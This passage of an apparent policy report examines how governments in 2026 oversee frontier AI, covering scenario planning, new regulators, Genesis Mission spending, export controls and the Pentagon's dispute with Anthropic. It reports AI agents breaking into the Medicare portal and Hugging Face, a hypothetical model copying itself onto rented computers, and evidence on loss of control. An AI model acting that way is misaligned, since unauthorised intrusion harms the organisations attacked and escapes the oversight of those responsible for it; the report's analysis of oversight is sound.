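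The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which AISI helped to prepare, sets out five scenarios for officials to test their plans against. In the mildest, "Slow Burn", progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In the most extreme, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost all mental work, misaligned systems pose severe risks, and developers neglect safety because they are racing each other. The document warns of "potentially even existential harms" if governments do nothing. It also lists AI operating outside human control among the dangers that could cause significant harm even without dramatic improvement in AI's capabilities.

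The Office gives no probabilities for the five futures, assumes that the UK government takes no action in any of them, and says that the document is not a statement of policy. Ministers have therefore received the warning without committing to a response.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, find a gap between such papers and the assessments that guide emergency planning. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away, or that assessors consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. It also treats AI as something that slowly worsens other risks, so it does not cover a sudden AI emergency. *AI Scenarios 2030*, by contrast, describes whole future worlds but not what officials would need to be able to do in them.

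Mengesha and colleagues propose starting from a concrete event, such as an unreleased model copying itself onto rented computers, and asking who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would let that agency shut the computers down. In a pilot, the team judged that some loss-of-control scenarios would require as many as 12 of the 13 government capabilities it had rated. None of those capabilities had a substitute, so one gap could make the whole response fail. Biological and cyber emergencies could draw more on existing systems. The team made these ratings itself and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, so the numbers are illustrative. But its questions are the right ones to ask, and Australian officials had to answer similar ones in September, after the event.

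In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for AI legislation with stricter duties for riskier systems and for an independent regulator able to punish violations. In TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, a Turkish report on the proposals, the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, says that the government is not acting with urgency and that with a wait-and-see approach it will notice growing risks too late. The committee was mainly concerned with AI's effects on people's rights, so its support for a law is little evidence of concern about misaligned agents.

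The House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade addresses the problem much more directly. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* describes its proposal for a regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, block a model's release and suspend services. These powers would apply while a company was still developing a system, which is when the agents of 2026 caused problems. The committee would keep the regulator separate from AISI, whose testing depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. It also listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of a legal right of access to models and of a duty to report incidents or near misses.

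The same committee argues that safeguards would help growth, because smaller businesses would be more confident about adopting AI and Britain could sell its testing expertise abroad. The argument seems designed to appeal to ministers who put growth first, and it may be correct for ordinary business software. It is less convincing as a case for a power to halt training, which a developer could avoid by training somewhere else. Britain has probably done more than any other government outside the two leading countries to find out what frontier models do, but no law yet lets it act on a bad result.

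### The European Union's market power

The EU has chosen to regulate AI through its AI Act, which applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company trained it. Developers of general-purpose models can face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Few companies would give up a market of about 450 million people, so the EU can regulate developers in California in a way that smaller countries can't.

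Loss of control is one of four systemic risks in the Act's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they are meeting their duties. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined whether the evidence justifies including it. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception or self-replication, and judged the risk "weakly plausible", a label that describes the strength of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger. Most of the experiments used artificial settings, and none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in ordinary use.

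Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI's dangers, so their caution is credible. They advise regulators to invest in better testing without taking resources from dangers with stronger evidence. But the models they considered date from mid-2025 or earlier. The break-ins of 2026 provide some of the missing evidence, because agents attacked real organisations' computers. They provide little evidence about whether a model could copy itself and survive.

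The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, after companies complained that they could not prepare in time. The delay shows that worries about competitiveness now strongly influence EU policy. It has little bearing on loss of control, however, because the postponed rules mostly concern how customers use AI, and the duties for frontier developers are already in effect.

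The EU also wants its own computing capacity. The European Commission plans up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, partly so that European companies such as France's Mistral can train larger models. More European capacity would reduce the harm if an American company or government cut off access, but it would give the EU no more control over an agent running in the United States.

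### South Korea, Japan, India and the Gulf states

South Korea has chosen to build. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to its government and leading companies. It also specialises in the fast memory used in AI chips, and two of its companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it.

Japan wants to attract developers and has largely declined to use access to its market to influence them. Through its 2025 AI law, it asks companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalties. The dangers listed in the law are crime, leaks of personal data and breaches of copyright.

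India has focused on widening access to AI. By the end of 2025, its government was offering researchers and start-ups subsidised use of more than 38,000 AI chips.

The Gulf states have allied themselves with the United States, offering money, land and energy. In November 2025 the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met American security and reporting requirements. The US government has the stronger position because the Gulf states can pay for the chips but need its approval to buy them.

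### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia builds no frontier AI. Before 2026 its government expected to manage the dangers with existing laws and regulators, advised by a new AI Safety Institute, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave a speech in July, *AI in Australia's interests*, and Parliament set up an inquiry in August. At that point OpenAI had not yet told the government that one of its agents had broken into the Medicare portal.

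The public was uneasy too. In an August survey, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). AI was therefore already on Australia's agenda before the breach, which turned general unease into specific demands and gave ministers an example that anyone could understand.

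OpenAI's Jason Kwon apologised to the inquiry on 6 October, after Sam Altman declined to appear. Information Age reports that OpenAI had by then confirmed that its agents had obtained data, some of it non-public, from at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Kwon said OpenAI delayed telling those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. Kwon's reason, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, was that society's representatives should make more decisions "so we are not making all these decisions".

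The Australian inquiry sent the prime minister its early advice on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report on safety and incidents. The inquiry also wanted companies to show new models to Australia's security agencies early, as a condition of training models in the country.

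On 10 November, within seven weeks of making the breach public, Albanese announced a new regulator and mandatory standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by an Australian law firm, sets out six proposed duties:

- Keep security controls in place throughout development and use.
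- Identify and manage serious risks from the models.
- Allow independent evaluation.
- Notify the government of incidents rapidly.
- Publish a safety and security framework.
- Adapt when the standards change.

Australia plans to legislate in 2027. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that companies would have to notify the government of "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the companies' intentions. Few governments have proposed such a direct requirement. Australia has not yet decided which companies and models the duties would cover, how large the penalties would be or when the rules would start. Albanese called Australia the "first mover", which is an exaggeration because the EU already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

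A legal deadline for reporting could have removed most of the month that OpenAI waited after recording the intrusion, but not the weeks it took to record it. The proposed duty to maintain controls during development matters more for those weeks, if the regulator can check compliance.

The inquiry's final report addresses that question. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes its 46 recommendations. One would give evaluators "employee-like access" to a company's systems and activities. Another would stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of certain information it had to disclose, though they could still investigate independently. This protection would encourage companies to come forward early, but it could also shield a negligent company if regulators had no other way to learn what had happened, as was probably true in the Medicare case. None of the recommendations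 has legal force by itself.

Australia also wants the industry's investment. OpenAI and Anthropic have each agreed to be the main buyer of computing power at a large data centre that is awaiting clearance. The inquiry recommended a licensing system for these data centres and asked the government to consider reserving some of their capacity for public use. In *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, the Australian Academy of Science objects that the final report offers no way to fund the public computing that researchers need, and proposes a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI companies and data-centre operators. More domestic computing would help Australian science but would not have prevented the agent from getting into the Medicare portal.

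### Leverage over developers abroad

Australia has about 28 million people, so an AI company could leave its market without losing much. Australia's best leverage at the moment is probably its control over approvals for data centres. Companies short of computing power want sites with land and electricity, and the government can ask for something in return. But other countries offer sites too, and once a data centre is running, the company already has what it wanted. Both companies' support for a reporting duty is also weak evidence of Australia's influence, because reporting an incident is a much smaller burden than stopping a training run.

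Even the EU can't count on companies accepting its terms. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from Europe, complaining of unpredictable regulation. Withholding a model protects European users from a dangerous product, but not from an agent that breaks into their computers while running on its developer's own systems, as in the Medicare case. The AI Act also exempts models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market, and this exemption could cover the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack.

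Foreign governments also find it hard to learn what happens inside an American laboratory, as Australia's dependence on OpenAI's email showed. Information Age reports that, according to messages tabled in parliament, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The Australian inquiry suggests that companies training abroad could satisfy its evaluation rules through the international network of AI security institutes. This would save each country the cost of its own inspectors. But AISI, probably the most experienced of these institutes outside the United States, has no legal right to enter a laboratory or see a model.

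The United States has influence that these governments lack. Foreign customers had no say, for example, when the White House asked Anthropic to limit access to Mythos. The US government can also retaliate against rules it dislikes. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he said discriminated against American technology companies. A government that depends on American chips, models and military protection has to weigh that threat before trying to delay a model's release.

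The Netherlands and South Korea have a different sort of leverage, because American developers can't easily replace ASML's machines or Korean memory. Either country could in theory slow frontier AI by restricting exports, and the Netherlands already restricts sales to China at American urging. But new restrictions would take months or years to reduce the supply of computing power, and they wouldn't stop a misaligned agent running on existing chips. They would also hurt the country's most valuable companies and risk American retaliation.

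Some ministers hope to gain influence by writing rules that others adopt. Penny Wong, Australia's foreign minister, told the Senate that her country had helped shape the international order on nuclear non-proliferation and online safety, and that "with artificial intelligence, we intend to do it again", according to Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns*. Non-proliferation has inspectors who can count nuclear material, whereas in online safety Australia has used its own law to ban children under 16 from holding accounts on popular social media platforms. A company can comply with this ban by changing its service in Australia alone, but controlling a misaligned agent depends on what the company does wherever it runs the agent.

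## Whether the money, computing power and energy amount to mobilisation

The United States is investing a larger share of its national output in AI than it did in the atomic bomb or the Moon landing, but almost all of the money comes from private companies rather than the federal government. China's total investment is far smaller, though the state seems to fund a larger share of it. Neither government has directed investment toward a single technical goal.

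### The Genesis Mission

The US government's closest equivalent to a national AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on 24 November 2025. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the energy secretary, Chris Wright, also compared it to the Apollo programme.

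Wright's department runs 17 national laboratories with about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. Some of the laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project. The order requires the department to link the laboratories' supercomputers, data and instruments in one platform, train AI models on the government's scientific data, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research.

Genesis therefore applies AI to science and is not a project to build superhuman AI. For example, the 12 larger projects that the department funded in October 2026 include a computer model of a fusion device, a search for better ways to extract rare-earth elements, and an attempt to cut the design time for specialised chips from months to minutes (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*, 2026). Faster chip design might eventually help AI developers too. But Genesis's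 goals do not include training a general-purpose system to surpass the companies' models, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among its partners.

The order's safeguards are aimed at theft and espionage, and cover classified data, cybersecurity, export rules and the vetting of outside users. Trump also asked for a review of robotic laboratories in which AI could direct experiments, but the order doesn't address what should happen if that AI acts against its operators' wishes.

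Wright had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 to identify available computing power, 120 to choose the first data and models, and 240 to review the robotic laboratories. By 21 August 2026, after 270 days, he was to "seek to demonstrate" the platform on at least one challenge, if Congress had provided the money. Only this last deadline called for something that worked, after earlier ones for lists, plans and reviews.

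The department has since named 26 challenges and unveiled its platform. By October 2026 it had selected 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That is a busy first year for a research programme, but the number of projects does not show how much science they will produce.

IFP objects that Genesis has 26 challenges where the Manhattan Project had one goal. It also found that officials had drawn the challenges largely from projects already under way at the laboratories, and that their call for proposals used a different list of 21 priorities. IFP wants the department to choose a few goals with measurable results. The department seems to be adding challenges instead, since *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements* now reports 33.

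Darío Gil, who directs Genesis, has the overall aim of doubling the productivity and impact of US research and development spending, about $1 trillion a year, within a decade. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that he and two laboratory directors declined to define success by any single outcome.

A science programme can reasonably divide its effort among several projects. Groves pursued three ways of making bomb material at once, and he could compare them because all three led to the same product. Nobody can compare a fusion device with a database for crop research in that way. "Productivity and impact" has no agreed measure either, so in 2035 Gil's successors could probably claim to have doubled it whatever the results.

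Politics also discourages a narrower programme. IFP points out that choosing fewer goals would favour some laboratories and annoy the members of Congress who represent the others. Genesis has projects in all 50 states, which should help it survive but makes it harder to concentrate money on one objective.

### What Congress has paid for

About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Industry partners have promised another $2.5 billion, including computing time, access to models, and tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). These non-cash contributions are useful, but a company may value them at the full price it would charge a customer.

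The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing, which would support Genesis, but both chambers rejected the request. In November a Senate committee proposed capping funding for Genesis-related work at about $467.8 million. Congress had approved neither amount by late November, and the department was running on temporary funding due to expire on 11 December.

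IFP found that most of the money awarded by mid-2026 came from the department's regular budget. By then the department had awarded $320 million for the platform and invited bids for another $294 million. A 2025 budget law had added $265 million for AI in science and nuclear security. In Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. The disagreement may be partly about wording, because an official can see money moved within a fixed budget as a new priority, while a scientist whose project loses that money can see it as a cut.

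Gil told FedScoop that a lack of funding was limiting Genesis, even though he had shown committees exactly what he was doing and given demonstrations. By contrast, Congress funded the Manhattan Project in 1944 when only a few congressional leaders knew what the money was for.

The federal government also supports AI outside Genesis. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories, spread over several years. A 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including AI chips, in the year they start using it. The deduction mostly postpones tax, but it may be worth more to the largest companies than any grant. Because the companies choose what to buy, the deduction gives the government little control over the result.

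### Land, permits and electricity

The federal government has come closest to wartime methods in its handling of electricity. In May 2025 the Energy Department used emergency powers to order the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, days before its owner planned to close it, and later renewed the order. Officials said the region risked running short of power. Demand from data centres is one reason for that worry, though the plant serves everyone on the grid.

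In July 2025 Trump told agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data centre projects that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts, and to make federal land available for them. The Energy Department offered four of its own sites. One was Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which Groves obtained for the Manhattan Project in 1942. This time private developers were to pay for the buildings and own them.

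In November 2025 the department also lent $1 billion towards restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor's owner has agreed to sell the power to Microsoft. The $1 billion is a poor measure of public spending, because the loan will cost the government far less than that if the borrower repays it.

Data centres of all kinds used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, before most of the AI boom, while the Manhattan Project's Tennessee works used roughly 1% at their peak. AI has therefore passed the bomb project in physical scale, but it doesn't get the same priority for supplies. A 2025 Texas law requires large new data centres to let the grid operator cut off their power in an emergency before it cuts off households. Faster permits help AI companies join the queue for power, but don't move them ahead of other customers.

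### The military as a customer

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though the companies may receive much less. In December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial AI models to its roughly three million staff, starting with Google's Gemini.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, went further in a January 2026 AI strategy, in which he wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He also accepted that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The strategy is one of the few official American documents to compare those two risks. Thirty days leaves little time to find out how an unfamiliar model behaves with access to military systems. Trump's June 2026 order on cyber defence added no test for misalignment.

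Military spending on AI is hard to measure because budgets mix it with other things. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones and uncrewed vessels. For 2027 it asked for more than $50 billion for autonomous warfare. The 2027 request would be about 0.16% of national output, well above anything for Genesis. If Congress grants it, the United States could be said to be mobilising for drones. But a drone can fly with software far simpler than frontier AI, and buying thousands of them would not bring the government closer to building or controlling the most capable models.

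### Denying chips to China

A state can also improve its position by keeping inputs from a rival. During the Second World War, the United States and Britain set up a joint body to buy up the world's uranium. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

Export controls cost the government little, because it pays only for enforcement while companies such as Nvidia lose the sales. They also have a large gap. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), an Italian report, says that the rules ban direct sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but do not stop those companies from using the chips remotely. A developer in Beijing can rent computing power in another country and train a model there.

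The Trump administration has also loosened export controls, agreeing in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip though not its best. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and fund Nvidia's research. That may be a sensible commercial strategy, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that America is in an all-out race in which computing power is the scarcest input.

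### What the companies spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). By the end of September they had spent over $515 billion, compared with about $410 billion in all of 2025.

The 2026 total would equal about 2.3% of US output, almost six times the peak share of either the Manhattan Project or Apollo. But it overstates the American AI effort, since some of the money goes on data centres abroad and some has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of spending in the third quarter, and the rest included spending on warehouses and delivery vans.

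In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, Klein (2026) uses national statistics instead, and finds that American businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5% of output in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. The increase of 1.2 percentage points, a more cautious estimate of the boom, would come to about $380 billion a year. As a share of output, that is still three times the peak of either earlier programme.

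AI spending compares even less well with the Manhattan Project once imports are counted. Much of it goes on imported goods, so its net contribution to American output is smaller than the amount spent (Econbrowser, *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3*, 2026). Most of the Manhattan Project's money paid for work done at home. A country that buys its most important equipment abroad is committing resources, but it depends on suppliers it can't command.

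The table separates money promised from money paid. It shows each sum as a percentage of 2026 US output, about $32 trillion, as though the whole sum were spent in that year.

| | Amount | Status | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' commitments to Genesis | Over $5 billion | Announced | 0.016% |
| Industry's contributions to Genesis | $2.5 billion | Announced, largely in kind | 0.008% |
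| New Energy Department AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | Requested, rejected by both chambers | 0.004% |
| Genesis work in the Senate draft | Up to $467.8 million | Proposed | 0.001% |
| AI for science and nuclear security in the 2025 budget law | $265 million | Budgeted | 0.001% |
| Genesis platform | $320 million | Awarded | 0.001% |
| Four companies, all of 2026 | $720 billion to $740 billion | Forecast | 2.3% |
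| Four companies, January to September 2026 | Over $515 billion | Spent | 1.6% |

The rows for Genesis overlap, so they can't be added together. Even the largest amount is about one twenty-fifth of what a programme on the old scale would cost, which is 0.4% of output.

Forecasts for private spending go much higher. The economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh expects $10.3 trillion of investment in American AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6% of output a year, according to Mint's *The AI build-out is becoming the biggest economic bet in US history*. Companies would have to keep finding lenders and shareholders willing to fund it for another six years.

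### China, Europe and the Gulf

The Croatian-language Forbes article *Ulaganja SAD-a u umjetnu inteligenciju dosegnut će 2% BDP-a* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm TS Lombard that China spends about 0.4% of its output on data centres and the United States spends about 2% on AI and data centres. China's figure includes both public and private spending, so it is not directly comparable to the cost of a state programme.

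Chinese government spending on AI is hard to separate from company spending because the state owns the telecoms firms and the largest banks. Analysts at Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that China would invest 600 billion to 700 billion yuan in AI that year, with the government providing about 400 billion. The government's portion would be nearly 0.3% of Chinese output. As a share of output, that would be many times what the US federal government spends on AI and not far below what it spent on Apollo at its peak, though the comparison rests on one bank's estimate.

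China's chip funds are better documented, but their size is easy to exaggerate. The third national chip fund, set up in 2024, has capital of 344 billion yuan, and a related AI fund launched in 2025 has 60 billion. Such funds invest their capital over many years. Even if the chip fund spent everything within five years, its spending would equal about 0.05% of China's annual output, and much of it would go into chips for cars, phones and machinery.

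Local governments subsidise AI too. Shanghai and Shenzhen issue vouchers that cover part of a company's computing bill, and some provinces have reportedly halved electricity costs for data centres that use Chinese chips. Officials have also reportedly told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign chips. Beijing has been willing to accept worse chips now to depend less on the United States later, which fits its stress on self-reliance. If its overriding aim were to train the best model next year, it would let developers use every chip they could buy.

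Other governments have committed much less in absolute terms:

- **European Union.** In February 2025 it announced €200 billion for AI, of which private investors were to provide €150 billion. The sum includes €20 billion for the planned gigafactories.
- **United Kingdom.** Its 2025 spending review allotted £2 billion to the government's AI plan, or less than 0.02% of output a year.
- **Gulf states.** TS Lombard puts Saudi Arabia's AI spending at 0.7% of output. Much of the region's investment passes through state-backed companies such as Humain and G42.

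Saudi Arabia may therefore be the country where state-directed AI spending takes the largest share of economic output. The money goes mostly to data centres filled with American chips, and the US government can block further chip sales.

### The five-part test applied

| | Share of output | One goal, deadline | Central direction | Power to compel | First call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | No | No | Partly | No | No |
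| US federal effort as a whole | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Chinese state effort | Possibly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Genesis is rated "partly" on central direction because Gil controls the Energy Department's awards, but the other agencies keep their own budgets. No one has that much control over the federal effort as a whole, and the Super Intelligence Force has no publicly known budget. The government has used compulsion on a power plant and has pressured AI companies, but it hasn't ordered anyone to build a model.

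China's state could compel its companies far more easily. It also has targets with deadlines for the spread of AI, though these don't amount to one technical goal. Xi has complained that departments scatter their efforts, which is a good reason to doubt that central direction works as well as intended.

Neither the United States nor China has mobilised for frontier AI as the United States did for the atomic bomb. The United States falls short of that mainly because its government has left the decisions to companies. China falls short more because it lacks a goal than because of how much the state spends, and better spending figures would not change that.

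### Whether private money is enough

If the aim is to have the most capable AI, the American government has little need to mobilise, because companies are already building it with their own money. A state programme would compete with them for the same chips, engineers and electricity, and might only raise their price. Similarly, IFP argues that industry outspends the government so heavily on computing that the Energy Department may do better to coordinate and take on early risks than to lead. Operation Warp Speed also shows that a government can get results from private companies for under 0.1% of economic output.

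However, private money can disappear. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in a single day after reporting their third-quarter results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Google, Meta and Amazon invested more cash than their businesses generated. Fitzgerald still expects the four to spend about $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry slows sharply. If investors instead cut their funding, a government that had relied on them would have to replace some of the money or accept a smaller effort.

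Critics of relying on companies have a different objection, that private spending comes with no public goal or duty of safety. Most of it does lack a public goal. Companies buy chips to serve their customers and train their next models, and the same chips can be used to improve advertising or run a hospital's records. Genesis directs a small amount of computing power to a public purpose, much of it in areas such as fusion that companies might neglect.

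The EU's AI Act imposes some safety duties on AI companies, and courts can make them pay for harm. But neither obliges them to spend more on control as they spend more on chips, even though every new data centre lets them run more agents that someone has to monitor. OpenAI began its costly search for misaligned conduct only after its agents had broken into other people's systems.

A state programme would not necessarily be safer. The Atomic Energy Commission was legally responsible for safety but neglected it when it wanted a reactor built. Hegseth's strategy puts speed ahead of alignment even though no shareholders are pressing for it. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument for public rules and public spending on control than for a government takeover of the race.

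Such spending would not require mobilisation. One per cent of what the four companies expect to invest in 2026 is about $7 billion, which is more than all the federal commitments to Genesis but only about 0.02% of national output. Deciding what to buy would be harder, because there is no accepted theory of what would keep a much more capable AI system under control. Groves could order uranium because physicists had told him what a bomb needed. A well-funded programme on misalignment would have to start with many projects that might fail, as Genesis has, but it would need a clearer idea than Genesis has of what would count as success.

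## How far governments control the companies that build frontier AI

A government can influence what a private AI company builds and whom it sells to without owning the company. In the United States the main instruments, from weakest to strongest, are voluntary review, contracts, shareholdings, compulsion under the Defense Production Act, and ownership. Since 2023 the US government has used several of these, mostly to get powerful models for itself or to keep them from others, and seldom to check whether a company can control its own systems.

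| Instrument | Who can use it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | A developer, by offering a model | No duty to take part |
| Contracts | Any agency that buys AI | The company can refuse the terms |
| Shareholdings | The president, by agreement with the company; Congress, by law | Price and the company's consent, unless Congress legislates |
| Defense Production Act | The president, or departments acting for him | A national-defence purpose, the courts, renewal by Congress |
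| Ownership | In practice, Congress | Fair compensation, the loss of key staff |

The ranking reflects how much control each instrument legally allows. In practice, a company may accept a weak instrument because it fears a stronger one, as OpenAI probably did in June 2026.

### Voluntary review

Under Trump's June 2026 order, which followed the alarm over Mythos, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order left the details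 to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

The classified test determines which models the government examines, but the order sets no pass mark for release, imposes no penalty for failure and gives the government no power to hold a model back. The framework that officials finished in August may fill this gap, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published the framework by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*), so smaller developers can hardly prepare for the framework.

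Events in June are a better guide to what happens when officials object to a model. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, a related Anthropic model for the general public. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says this ended public access to both models. The Cairo Review reports that officials believed someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's cloud business had apparently alerted them. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The restrictions were temporary.

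Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch but the government had asked for a limited one. By 8 July the administration had approved a general release.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concludes that the review is voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already called it a de facto licensing regime in June. That description fits both releases, though two cases within a month don't establish a lasting system. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing unless a statute authorised it. For Anthropic's models, the administration used export-control law, which Congress wrote to keep technology from foreigners.

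The review also missed the most serious danger of that summer. Three days after news of the GPT-5.6 approval, OpenAI's agents, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, began breaking into Hugging Face. Officials had considered who should be able to use the model, and their approval may have been sound for that purpose, but it did not cover agents running inside OpenAI.

Companies also let CAISI test their models voluntarily. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated earlier agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so it too depends on the companies' consent.

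### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A contract normally gives a government only what the supplier agrees to sell. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The radio station WFMD reports that the Pentagon's spokesman said it wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons that operate without human involvement. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about whether a supplier could set limits on the military than about what Claude should do.

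On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new term. Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon had threatened to drop Anthropic, to label it a supply-chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its limits. He called the last two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Anthropic refused the term on 26 February.

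The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered its offices to remove the software within 180 days. The government also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

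Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions about them. One concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled on 27 August that Hegseth had misused that law. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In her order, she described the government's record as "slim".

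The other law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Hegseth's decision under this law. The Pentagon cited a case in which Claude would not help researchers at one agency, and said that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of Claude's terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to fear loss of life if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority also held that the law did not require bad intent, while the dissenting judge thought it did.

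Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban.

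The Pentagon has found it hard to do without Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed.

The Pentagon's concern was reasonable, because a commander needs to know whether a system will work in the middle of an operation. But it could have bought a different model without trying to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor. Other developers have now seen how the Pentagon may respond if they keep limits on military use of their models. The appeals court's reasoning could also serve safety, since it would let the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose AI agents behaved dangerously without anyone intending it, but the Pentagon has shown no sign of using it that way.

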